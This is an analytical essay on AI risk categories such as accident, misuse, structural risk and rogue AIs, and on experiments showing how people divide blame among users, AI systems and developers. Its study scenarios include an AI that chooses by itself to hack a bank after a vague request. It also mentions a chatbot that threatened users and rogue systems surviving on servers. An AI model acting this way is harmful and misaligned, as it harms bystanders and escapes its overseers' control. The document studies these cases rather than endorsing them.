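Rohin Shah made the objection that Krueger found hardest to answer. Shah wrote that when a company deploys a product, "accident" sounds more like an accusation, because it leads people to ask why the company didn't deal with the problem. People call the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" sounds as if "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". He agreed with Krueger that "accident" conveys a lack of blame when nobody is deploying a technology or product.

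Krueger called this a good point and conceded that there was a rhetorical argument against "structural" even where it describes reality better. But Krueger worried that "accident" leads people to think the solution is for AI developers to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful. On this view, "structural" may be the better term for finding a remedy, even if "accident" is better for assigning blame.

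Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) illustrate both halves of that trade-off in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, which also studies the 737 MAX crashes, along with Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The normalization of deviance is a sociologist's term for the process by which an unsafe practice comes to seem normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. They argue that AI developers are prone to the same drift, "not through negligence or malice".

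Yet their account of Boeing includes much that an ordinary reader would call negligence. Boeing modified an old airframe because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new one. It gave more power to software that pushed the plane's nose down, and let that software depend on a single sensor. Barkett and colleagues write that "Boeing's engineers knew the risks" and that commercial pressure overrode their concerns. They frame these damning facts gently, much as Shah would have predicted.

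Their remedies, however, go beyond asking companies to be careful. They want safety teams that can halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship, and outside evaluators who do not need the developer's cooperation. They also doubt that new accountability mechanisms alone would be enough. This supports Krueger's half of the trade-off, because a structural explanation that is lenient toward the people involved can still lead to strict rules for their employers.

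Shah, Farquhar and a third commenter, Scott Emmons, later co-wrote Google DeepMind's 2025 taxonomy. Its phrase for structural risks, "no single agent is at fault", closely resembles Shah's remark. Emmons had asked only where the term "structural" came from, and another reader pointed to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. There is no evidence that the thread shaped the taxonomy.

### Looking for a better word

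A commenter called lc asked what Krueger would say instead. One suggestion was "disaster", by analogy with insurers who say "collision" to avoid implying anything about fault. Rob Bensinger objected that deliberately using AI to kill many people would also be a disaster, so the word could not make the distinction people wanted.

Evan Murphy proposed "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Bensinger replied that machine learning researchers hearing about "recklessness risk" would notice that they did not feel reckless at work and conclude that they were off the hook. They might also start arguing about developers' psychology and neglect the properties of the AI itself. Bensinger's own objection to "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

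Bensinger has a point about how people judge themselves. Barkett and colleagues say that the managers and engineers who approved the *Challenger* launch sincerely believed it was safe. But Bensinger's argument is about how to persuade researchers. People can be negligent without feeling negligent, and a court can find them so without their agreement. Krueger's post included a slide of legal notions of culpability, one of which Krueger later explored more literally. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen* considers whether American law on reckless endangerment could apply to developers of dangerous AI. It concedes that the bar for such a case seems high because of legal reluctance to speculate about what might kill people. Although "reckless" is a harsher word than "accident", so far it has little more legal force against a developer whose system has not yet hurt anyone.

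Other people wanted to use "accident" because they thought it was strict. *Proposal*, a LessWrong post from May 2023, urged people to describe unaligned AI as an accident risk, in the sense of an industrial accident. Its author reasoned that society does not let someone run heavy machinery just because they have good intentions or a brilliant safety plan, and ought to treat AI the same way. One reader responded with a link to Krueger's post. Another thought the word was a poor fit for greedy, overconfident people who deliberately build something they cannot control.

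A commenter called Dagon thought no neutral word was available. Dagon wrote that the line between accident and negligence "is always a bit political" and that listeners would correctly hear a new word as an attempt to move responsibility from "a risk that might happen" to particular people imposing it on everyone else. Dagon meant this partly as a caution, but it also fairly describes what Krueger wanted. The existing word is not neutral either, since keeping "accident" leaves responsibility where it is.

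### Sorting by remedy

A user called zeshen gave the plainest version of the first reply, that the categories sort causes and remedies without assigning blame. In zeshen's examples, better safety protocols can prevent deaths that happen when someone mistakes a real gun for a prop, school shootings call for laws and security, and deaths in war call for better international relations. Zeshen considered accident and misuse useful ideas because they also lead to different remedies, but agreed with Krueger that most AI risk is neither, and thought that blaming the nearest cause is often misleading.

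Krueger allowed that the split might help "in some very limited contexts", but could not recall a written example that was not counterproductive, and said that AI is very unlike guns. This answer was weak, and Krueger could have argued instead that "accident" is too broad a category for choosing remedies. A developer that did not know about a flaw needs better testing, while one that found the flaw and released the system anyway needs a regulator, a liability rule or a different chief executive. Sorting strictly by remedy is therefore a reason to separate the two cases, which is most of what Krueger was asking for.

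Bensinger showed most clearly that a category can ignore blame. Bensinger wrote that the real division is between catastrophes that an AI's developers intended and those they did not. If someone tries to become dictator with an AI but fails to make it obey, the result counts as an accident, because what the would-be dictator wanted no longer matters. Hardly anyone would think this person blameless. Krueger asked whether "intended" meant that the developers sought the outcome or only that they could predict it, and suggested "unintentional" as a better word in most cases.

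Byrnes wanted to keep some distinction of this kind because newcomers tend to assume that an extinction risk from AI must involve a villain, "even after the first 25 times" Byrnes explains otherwise. Krueger accepted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had probably simplified usefully in making a similar point.

### Where each side moved

Krueger added two notes to the post. In the first, Krueger acknowledged that many readers take "accident" to mean only a result that nobody deliberately selected, but maintained that people do not usually use the word that way. In the second, Krueger narrowed the complaint, saying the main objection was "not to the use of 'accident' and 'misuse'" but to treating them as a dichotomy.

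Byrnes agreed that the dichotomy is a poor one, giving the example of two countries at war that each order an AI to win, with humanity dying in the crossfire. Neither AI does anything its designers didn't want, and neither country has to be a bad actor, so the catastrophe is neither an accident nor misuse. Byrnes promised to add clarifying words in future, but still wanted to say "accident" whenever an AI does things its designers never wanted, no matter how reckless the designers were.

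Byrnes and Krueger disagreed about what is likely to happen. Byrnes suspected that this was part of the quarrel, and tested the idea by asking whether Krueger would still object if a browser extension replaced every "accident" with a long phrase about an incident that the people who ran "the AGI code" did not intend. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work.) Krueger would still object, partly because people who say "accident" often go on to reason as if nobody could have foreseen the result. Krueger also objected to "the AGI code" because it assumes a single program and so rules out many of the possible risks.

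Byrnes had drawn a chart that separated two problems, writing a manual for building AGI safely and getting everyone to follow it. Krueger replied that countries could agree not to build dangerous systems at all, and that "never" would be easier to coordinate around than "not until it is safe". Byrnes thought such an agreement might buy time, but that countries would eventually need the manual. Who is right depends on how many organizations can build such systems, how hard they compete and whether governments can stop them, and a survey about the word "accident" can't settle that.

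This disagreement matters more for the depoliticization charge, because a technical manual leaves open who decides whether to build the system. Krueger did not consistently side with the critics. When Murphy defended "misuse" as a name for operators who do unsavory things with an obedient AI, Krueger wanted to concentrate on extinction, because lesser harms easily become "too political, making coordination harder". Someone who thinks the concentration of power is the main issue would find that alarming. Krueger's remedy has since become openly political. In the Merion West interview *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger calls for an end to the "reckless race" to superintelligence, with governments doing most of the enforcing.

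## Experiments on whether naming a cause moves blame

The first reply, that the categories sort causes without assigning blame, depends partly on whether readers who see an incident filed under "misuse" can note the cause without also judging who is to blame. Girasek's survey about the word "accident" did not ask about blame, but other researchers have.

A 2008 experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser gives reason to doubt that people judge cause separately from blame. In their story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants may take and professors may not, though professors do anyway. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, leaving the receptionist none to write down an important message. People tended to agree that the professor caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant did. Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe later argued that this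 tendency is useful, because a broken rule is usually a good place to intervene. That is close to Grey and Segerie's reason for sorting risks by cause. But it also means that people have often already decided who broke a rule when they name "the cause".

### The Zonda bank experiments

The most direct evidence about AI comes from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), which reports five online experiments with about 690 British and American adults. Each participant read a short invented story in which a hack of "Zonda National Bank" costs the bank and its clients millions of dollars. In most versions, a widely used AI system carries out the hack after talking to a user, Henry Brown. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the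 outcome. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without that party.

In the first experiment, Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decides by itself to rob accounts. The 50 participants gave the AI 80 for causation and 78 for blame, and gave Brown 42 and 45. The second experiment varied how much the AI decided, and the fourth added the company that developed it:

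| Story | User (cause / blame) | AI (cause / blame) | Developer (cause / blame) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | Absent |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | Absent |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 / 49 | 78 / 73 | Absent |
| User orders the hacking, developer ignored its own test results | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
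| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking, developer tested too little | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |

The taxonomies would call the first and fourth stories misuse and the others misalignment. When the story mentioned no company, people mostly blamed the user for misuse and the AI for misalignment, the pattern critics fear. But nobody asked them about the developer, so their answers cannot show that they would have excused it.

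Participants who did read about the developer judged it harshly. In the misuse story, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could identify banking infrastructure and suggest attacks, but the company released the system anyway to outpace competitors. Participants rated its blame at 78 and Brown's at 88, so they blamed both the company and the criminal heavily. In the misalignment story, the developer had skimped on security tests, and participants blamed it more than the AI that robbed the bank. This supports defenders of the categories, since people can read a story about misuse and still blame the company. But the story also described what the company did wrong, which a category name does not do.

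Participants blamed the developer about as much for ignoring a known danger as for failing to look for one. Lawyers, and some of the people who argued with Krueger about "accident", would judge ignoring a known danger more harshly. But the two stories differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that the public ignores the distinction.

Adding the developer to the misalignment story reduced Brown's blame from 50 to 36, a barely statistically significant drop, and hardly changed the AI's rating. Brown's blame fell even though he went grocery shopping in the new story while the AI ran unsupervised. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that plans and a tool that acts. Brown's blame in the misalignment story then fell to 28, although he had done nothing different. Describing an AI system in more detail can apparently make the person involved seem less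 important. This version had no developer, so it doesn't show whether a company would also receive less blame.

People also held humans to a higher standard than machines. In the third experiment, the AI asks for money and Brown chooses to hack the bank. His blame rating was 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice.

Carro and Lagnado describe how people judge, and they don't propose a liability rule. They think their findings matter to the law because liability normally requires that the defendant's conduct was a cause of the injury, and courts often use common sense to decide what counts as a cause. They also think the findings count against the "responsibility gap", the worry that once AI systems act autonomously enough, people will no longer be held responsible for what they do. Participants in their experiments kept blaming humans, especially developers. Carro and Lagnado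 caution, however, that people may be assuming more human control over AI than exists.

The experiments have two limits as evidence in the dispute over taxonomies. First, causation and blame are different judgments, though their ratings usually moved together. The AI that obeyed Brown's criminal order got 62 for causation and only 47 for blame, much as one might say that a gun caused a death without blaming the gun. Second, the labels changed along with the facts, so the experiments show how people respond to different events but cannot isolate the effect of a name. The misuse stories call Brown "a malicious user", while the misalignment stories call him just a user, and one role-swapped story has a "rogue AI system".

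### Where the machine's share goes

If people blame a machine, someone else still has to pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to each act as a juror in two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. About 36 percent gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

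In the manuscript case, three jurors had each assigned 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. After the AI was removed from the case, one juror moved its whole share to the company. Another increased the other three shares proportionally, which raised the company's to 47 percent. The third assigned 25 percent to the victim, 45 to the user and 30 to the company, so the company's share fell by 10 points.

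In 73 percent of the judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or the victim. That figure includes people like the second juror, who arguably just scaled up the remaining shares in proportion. In 27 percent, the user or victim received more blame than proportional scaling would have given them. The higher figure is the right one if a company should answer for its AI as it does for an employee, a position that Nguyen and colleagues discuss without quite adopting. The lower figure is better evidence that people actively favored the company.

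Either figure counts against the view that locating a cause in the machine is harmless. One juror gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting the data and the company none, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another reasoned that if a machine cannot be accountable, its creator should bear the burden. Both are natural reactions to hearing that an AI misbehaved.

The same experiment contains some of the best evidence for the first reply. Jurors answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally, the one with more of the duty and ability got at least as much fault as the other in 84 percent of comparisons, against about 58 percent expected by chance. So people can treat cause as a starting point and go on to ask about duty.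 Unlike newspaper readers, however, these jurors had just had a lesson in legal fault and were answering questions that prompted them to think about duty.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend letting a victim collect full compensation from any party that carelessly deployed or used the AI. This would help when blame shifts to a user who has no money, but not when it shifts to the victim.

People also disagree about how much to blame the machine when the harm is subtler than a robbery. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 frequent chatbot users aged 18 to 29 about eleven invented conversations, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one, and asked who was responsible for any manipulation. When the chatbot posed as a licensed counselor, 22 participants named the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it produced a list of dubious academic references,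 13 named the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. Six blamed the user for being taken in by flattery.

Participants who saw the behavior as deliberate design tended to blame the company, while those who saw it as a quirk of the technology tended to blame the model. This suggests that the word "misalignment" could move blame away from the developer, since it describes the behavior as unintended. The inference is tentative because the sample was small and young and the interviewers never varied the wording. One participant thought the company's disclaimer put it "in a grey area", which is roughly Maitra and colleagues' complaint about disclaimers.

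### Changing the words and keeping the facts

A fairer way to test labels is to give people the same facts in different words. In the classic example, by Fausey and Boroditsky, a Mrs. Smith reaches for a napkin at dinner and a candle falls over. People blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, when they read that "she toppled the candle" than when they read that "the candle toppled". Another team later replicated the result.

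Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, ran a similar experiment on AI. Participants read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous home cure for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. Half of the 122 students in the final sample read that Dr. A.I. "made an error". The others read that the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I., in a version where the company was the subject of more sentences. Petersen and Almor concluded that the first wording made people hold the company less responsible, and warned that talking about AI as an agent is dangerous.

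The evidence is weaker than the warning suggests. The average rating of the company's responsibility was 72 when the AI was described as an agent and 69 when it was described as an instrument, a small difference in the opposite direction from the one the warning predicts. The effect on the company appeared only in a statistical model that also accounted for people's experience with AI. The ratings were skewed, which was a good reason to look beyond averages, but the result needs replicating. An older experiment, *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, did find that people assigned more responsibility to an art program when it was described as an agent rather than a tool, but it concerned credit for a picture and involved no injured patient.

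Studies of road crashes offer larger samples. Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019), in *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*, gave 999 people one of three versions of a news article about a driver killing a pedestrian. According to Rutgers' *News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes*, readers of the usual kind of report tended to blame the pedestrian, while readers of the version that said "crash" and made the driver the subject were much less likely to do so.

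Von Schneidemesser and Caviola repeated the experiment in Germany with 1,537 people in *Language Matters* (2025). When the article said "collision" instead of "accident" and said a driver, rather than a car, hit the pedestrian, the share of responsibility readers assigned to the pedestrian fell from 48.9 to 44.4 percent, and the driver's share rose from 43.5 to 48.1 percent. Because the researchers changed several words at once, the experiment does not settle the dispute over the word "accident", but it does show that the wording of a short article can shift responsibility by about 4.5 percentage points.

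The third version in each country is a useful analogy for the structural category, because it presented the crash as part of a pattern. The German article mentioned that drivers had already killed five pedestrians that year and added details about the road. German readers became more supportive of changes to streets and less supportive of campaigns telling people to be careful. They also gave the driver more responsibility, 54.8 percent, and the pedestrian only 33.2 percent. In the American study, by contrast, the pattern slightly lowered blame on the driver, raised blame on other factors and increased support for fixing the system, according to Goddard and colleagues' op-ed about their results, *Hey Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims* (2019).

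A structural account seems to help people see structural remedies, as Krueger hoped. Whether it also excuses the driver, as Rohin Shah feared, may depend on the details. The German version also dropped the driver's excuse of not having seen the pedestrian, which could explain the difference.

### What to do about people who blame the AI

In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion piece in the journal PNAS, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that people's blame of AI is useful. They agree that an AI cannot be responsible, since it has no moral understanding and cannot make amends, and that companies can hide behind an algorithm. But they think scholars who dismiss blame of AI as scapegoating discard evidence about what went wrong.

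Killoran and Park sort complaints into three kinds. "I don't know how it works" points to a lack of transparency, and so to designers. "I couldn't change what it decided" points to an institution that has taken authority away from people. "It should never allow that to happen" points to a broken moral or safety norm, which may involve several kinds of liability. Their main example is a lawsuit alleging that the insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm with a 90 percent error rate to deny care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made the decisions. Even if a patient's family blames "the algorithm", they have noticed something investigators should pursue.

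This resembles the first reply, because it treats a cause as something to investigate and leaves the judgment about blame until later. But somebody has to do the investigating. Nguyen and colleagues told jurors outright that the AI could not bear fault, and many of them still did not assign its share to the company. Killoran and Park offer a method for regulators and investigators, but no evidence yet that institutions using it reach better conclusions.

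In *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), the Washington think tank Brookings prefers to fix the language first. It objects to laws that say AI "makes" a decision, because people chose the data, the thresholds and how to use the output. It recommends that statutes say systems "classify" or "score", and keep "decide" for people and institutions. Instead of saying that AI verifies identity, a law could name the contractor that runs a face-matching program, the developer that trained it and the thresholds it uses.

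Much of the research behind this recommendation concerns people's tendency to trust human-like software, which is different from excusing its maker. The recommendation is still sensible, because a law that names a contractor gives a court somebody to question. It also applies to the taxonomies, where "rogue AIs" sounds much more human-like than "misalignment". However, removing every active verb would lose information. An investigator at Zonda National Bank would want to know that the AI, not Brown, chose to hack the bank. The sentence "The developer's AI system chose to hack the bank" includes that fact and also identifies the company.

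### The experiment that seems to be missing

None of these researchers kept an incident fixed and changed only its taxonomy category, and there may be no published experiment that does. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. It could use the invented case of the loosened phishing filter, because a user, a company and a rival all had a part in it. One group would read the case under the heading "misuse", another under "organizational risk", another under "structural risk" and a fourth with no heading. "Misalignment" would need a different case, such as the one about the bank.

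The researchers should ask separately who caused the losses, who had a duty to prevent them, who deserves blame and who should pay. To test the first reply, they would have half of each group also read a sentence explaining that the categories group risks by remedy and do not assign fault. If the heading moved blame away from the company only when that sentence was missing, the first reply would work only for people who read the definitions. To test the depoliticization charge, they could ask participants whether the filter's strictness was a technical matter for the company or something the public should have a say in.

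Each version would need about 500 readers if a heading had about the same effect as the German rewording and opinions varied as much as they did about the developer in the bank stories. A survey would also miss the people who use taxonomies in their work. A second experiment could give officials a taxonomy sorted either by source or by damage, show them a new incident, and count how many of their proposed remedies put a duty on the developer.

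It would also be worth giving some readers a version that omits the company's decision to loosen the filter. The German results suggest leaving out that fact might matter more than any heading. Rewording the article lowered the pedestrian's share of responsibility by about 4 points, and adding facts about the road and the earlier deaths lowered it by another 11.

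## The Center for AI Safety's four categories, 2023

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* does not say that its categories leave blame aside. Hendrycks and his two coauthors introduce four sources of risk "that warrant intervention" and give each a type of cause: malicious use (intentional), AI race (structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). An internal cause starts in the AI system itself, which comes to pursue goals against human interests. The conclusion calls all four "proximate causes".

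The proximate cause of a harm is usually the one nearest to it, and a race rarely is. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a case in which competition leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its systems leaks, and a malicious user exploits it. Here the user is the proximate cause, with the race furthest from the harm. Hendrycks and colleagues use the case to show that the sources of risk contribute to one another, so they clearly don't think that naming the user fully explains the harm. A defender can therefore give the first reply on their behalf, although they never gave it themselves.

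*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* directly answers one charge, that focusing on catastrophe would draw attention away from the harms AI is causing now. In an appendix on twelve common questions, it replies that society can work on both, much as medical researchers study several diseases at once, and that present harms such as surveillance and inequality could grow into permanent ones. None of the twelve questions is about whether the categories protect companies, so a defender has to answer that charge with passages written for other reasons.

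### Liability under malicious use

The chapter on malicious use opens with the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Hendrycks and colleagues add that recklessness can be as dangerous as malice. They imagine researchers so excited about a biology model that they open-source it, letting anyone run and modify it. One team that judges the benefits worth the risk can do this, however cautious the others are. Later in the chapter they tell a story that begins with a startup sharing its model with approved researchers. The model leaks, and extremists use it to design a deadly virus.

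The remedies in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also begin with developers. The paper proposes requiring developers to show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophe before open-sourcing it, so that outsiders would no longer have to prove it dangerous. It adds that developers should not use this rule as an excuse to hide harmless information, such as the training data details people need to investigate bias or copyright.

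They give strict liability as their preferred example, but say that any system of liability should at least make AI companies answer for harms they could have averted through more careful development, testing or standards. This minimum is close to the ordinary law of negligence. In the invented case of the loosened phishing filter, strict liability would require the company to repay the forty victims' savings even if it had tested the new filter thoroughly, but the minimum would require this only if more careful work would have stopped the emails.

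Either rule would let the victims of "misuse" collect damages from the developer, so this is good evidence for the second reply. It is weaker evidence that Hendrycks and colleagues blame developers, because strict liability does not require fault.

In the chapter, Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish "bottom-up" misuse by citizens from "top-down" misuse by governments and corporations. A corporation with powerful AI might manipulate customers into spending money against their own interests, or gain so much political influence that citizens' voices no longer matter. It might do so knowing that its systems harm people. This account of misuse is broader than Google DeepMind's definition, which leaves out a developer's own harmful use of its system.

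*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives less attention to top-down misuse when it turns to remedies. It acknowledges that keeping powerful AI in few hands might reduce terrorism but worsen inequalities of power, an unusually frank admission that a safety measure has political drawbacks. However, three of its four proposals (biosecurity, restricted access and detecting suspicious behavior) are aimed mainly at outsiders, and only liability clearly applies to a company that manipulates its own customers. The one-paragraph summary of malicious use at the front of the paper, which many people will have read instead of the chapter, also omits corporate manipulation.

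### Who must act on rogue AIs

Critics who think "misalignment" blames the machine have even more reason to object to "rogue AIs." Hendrycks and colleagues call control of AI "an inherent problem with this technology" and say it needs more technical work than the other three risks. A company could quote that in its defense, since people tend to blame manufacturers less for inherent problems.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* is harder on companies in its details. One chapter begins with two Microsoft chatbots: Tay, which started posting hateful messages within a day of its release in 2016, and Bing, which threatened users in 2023. The paper says Microsoft failed to learn from Tay and "continues to rush its products to market".

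Hendrycks and colleagues also say who must act. They would bar companies from deploying AI in high-risk settings until the companies have conclusively shown that it is safe. One use they would forbid is an open-ended request to "make as much money as possible", which is nearly what the user asked for in Carro and Lagnado's bank stories. Under this rule, the developer in those stories would have been at fault for letting its AI accept the request, whatever the AI then did. Hendrycks and colleagues also want countries to build a shared off-switch for AI systems and cloud providers to be legally liable if rogue systems survive on their computers.

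The rogue-AI chapter of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* proposes liability for the owners of servers but not for AI developers. Developer liability belongs there too by the reasoning of the malicious-use chapter, which argues that companies should be legally liable for the actions of their AIs, including failures to do what users intended. The Center for AI Safety's shorter web version similarly proposes legal responsibility for "misuse or failures". The research agenda at the end of the rogue-AI chapter asks industry, private foundations and governments to fund work on control, so the public would pay some of the cost of making companies' products controllable.

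The next table divides the main proposals for each category by whether they would bind anyone:

| Category | Would have legal force | Would depend on goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Developer liability; proof of minimal risk before open-sourcing | Removing dangerous biological knowledge from general-purpose models |
| AI race | Safety regulation; mandatory reports on training data; possibly public control | Keeping humans in charge of important decisions |
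| Organizational risks | Evidence of safety before training and deployment | A chief risk officer; outside testers; 30 percent of research scientists on safety |
| Rogue AIs | No high-risk use until proven safe; liability for cloud providers | More research on control |

Every category includes a duty for companies, which is more than one would expect if the blame-shifting charge were right. The organizational category relies most on companies' goodwill, which is a weakness because a company that suppresses warnings is unlikely to volunteer for an outside audit.

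### The companies they name

This paper gives the best evidence for the third reply, that the categories already cover corporate conduct. In the chapter on the AI race, Hendrycks and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying in February 2023 that "a race starts today". They also quote an internal email in which another Microsoft executive said it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later. They blame the Bhopal disaster, in which gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in India in 1984, partly on Union Carbide's cuts to maintenance and training.

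Hendrycks and colleagues consider unchecked AI races the most likely route to an existential catastrophe, whereas Grey and Segerie consider race dynamics an amplifier of other risks.

The chapter on organizational risks describes a subtler kind of misconduct called "safetywashing," in which a company exaggerates its commitment to safety, for example by advertising that commitment heavily while employing very few people to work on safety. A company can also present an improvement in its AI's reasoning as a safety advance by arguing that people prefer correct answers.

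The chapter's story shows how a company suppresses concerns. A chief risk officer, hired only to satisfy regulators, warns that the company's next model could help hackers. Other executives answer that competitors have done much less, and the officer gives in and signs. A hacker then uses the model to get further into a bank's network than anyone had before, and the company patches only that weakness. When the officer objects to the model after that, the chief executive replies that things turned out fine last time. The officer resigns, and a non-disparagement agreement keeps the reasons from the public. Terrorists then use the new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

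Most people would call that ending misuse, but Hendrycks and colleagues put the story under organizational risks and set nearly all of it in the company's meetings. It is the best example in the three taxonomies of using these categories without excusing a developer. It was also a fair guess about how companies behave. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report from that month that OpenAI employees had warned of weak oversight of model testing and that executives had dismissed the warnings to keep releases on schedule.

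### Compelled by evolution

Hendrycks and colleagues write quite differently about OpenAI and Anthropic, in a section on evolution. They argue that natural selection can operate on AI systems because the systems vary, developers copy features of successful systems into later ones, and some spread faster than others. They conclude that competition will favor systems that gain influence, whether or not those systems are good for people.

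Hendrycks and colleagues use OpenAI and Anthropic to argue that good intentions don't protect companies from competitive pressure. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and let in profit-seeking investors in 2019, "when faced with the need" to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which became convinced that it had to commercialize and now adds to the competition. The paper concludes that such employees' values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures", which compel companies to hurry "lest the company perish".

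This is a claim about individual companies, but evolution supports only a claim about the whole population. Selection can explain why most surviving companies are hasty, since careful ones shrink or close, but it doesn't show that any particular company had no choice. OpenAI could have stayed small, published safety research and let others build the largest models. Its leaders needed outside capital only because they wanted to stay at the frontier, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't ask whether that was the right goal.

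They could reply that OpenAI's restraint would have achieved little, because another company would have taken its place. That may be true, but it is an argument about consequences and doesn't clear OpenAI of blame, just as a getaway driver is still to blame even if the gang would have found another driver.

The same section contains the paper's clearest example of blame moving to a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues list examples of "selfish" behavior by AI, including systems that automate a task and leave many people jobless, and AI managers that lay off thousands of workers. They explain that a system can be selfish in this sense without malice or even any idea of what a human is. But their examples leave out the employer, who bought the system and decided to do without the workers.

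In its discussion of war, "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" warns that commanders could escape accountability for war crimes by blaming their automated systems, but it doesn't extend the warning to chief executives.

### In whose interest?

At the start of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues define the AI race as pressure to deploy AI unsafely "despite this being in no one's best interest". An invented example shows why that phrase matters.

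Two companies can each test a product properly or rush it out. If both test, each earns 3 million dollars. If both rush, each earns 2 million, because customers return faulty products. If only one rushes, it earns 4 million and the other earns 1 million. Whatever its rival does, each company earns more by rushing, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 1. So both rush and earn 2 million each, when they could have earned 3 million each by testing. Both should therefore welcome a law that makes them test.

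Now suppose the larger company would win most of the customers in a race and earn 3.5 million when both rush. It prefers the race to the law, and it has money for lobbyists. From outside, both companies still look trapped, but the larger one is racing by choice. Both versions leave out the customers who get hurt, who would prefer testing in either case.

Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a race ending in human extinction would be in "no one's best interest", because it would kill the winners too. But in the same chapter they also say that mass unemployment could make people dependent on the owners of AI systems. Those owners would benefit. A few pages after the definition, they say that the people who gain most from economic activity have an incentive to disregard its harms to others. This is more accurate than "no one's best interest", and it fits the critics' view that a race has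 beneficiaries.

The phrase doesn't quite hold even for extinction, because people may accept some chance of it if the stakes are high enough. In the Center for AI Safety's military example, leaders accept a 10 percent chance of extinction to avoid a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Executives might accept a smaller risk for a large enough fortune, as Krueger suggested. According to Quartz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap", but some people, including Amodei, stand to gain a great deal from AI.

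### Disasters without competitors

The organizational chapter would be the natural place to discuss companies that behave badly without being forced to, but its main examples are the *Challenger* explosion, the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island nuclear accidents, and a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues chose these cases because competitive pressure was low in all of them, which shows that disasters would still happen without competition.

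That is a sensible way to separate two causes, but it leaves a gap. Three of the four organizations belonged to governments, and the profit-seeking companies, Ford, Boeing and Union Carbide, appear in the race chapter, where competition explains their conduct. Neither chapter has an obvious example of a company that faces little competition and cuts safety because its owners want more money. The center partly fixes this in its web version, where it says, under organizational risks, that catastrophic accidents are a particular danger if organizations "prioritize profits over safety".

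The chapter's wording is also gentle in places. Hendrycks and colleagues say that "organizational negligence" led to the loss of *Challenger*, but they also cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that accidents are inevitable in complex systems, and they include tobacco in a list of products whose dangers people took years to discover. Cigarette companies knew about the dangers long before they admitted them, and a US federal judge ruled in 2006 that they had deceived the public for decades. Being slow to discover a risk is different from being slow to admit it, and AI companies could do either.

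### Did competition compel anyone in 2026?

Recent events allow a rough test of the idea that competition leaves companies no choice. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day. According to Lau and colleagues, OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

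On November 30 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and investors usually dislike delays. Amodei wrote that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it.

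Both companies are still in business, so competition evidently left them some room, though how much is less clear. Amodei said that six weeks was very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he was also presenting Anthropic as an example to the industry. In the same essay he called halting AI development "infeasible and undesirable", which are separate arguments. Nobody has to defend continuing if a halt is infeasible, but if a halt is merely undesirable, somebody has decided that the benefits justify the risks, and other people can dispute that decision.

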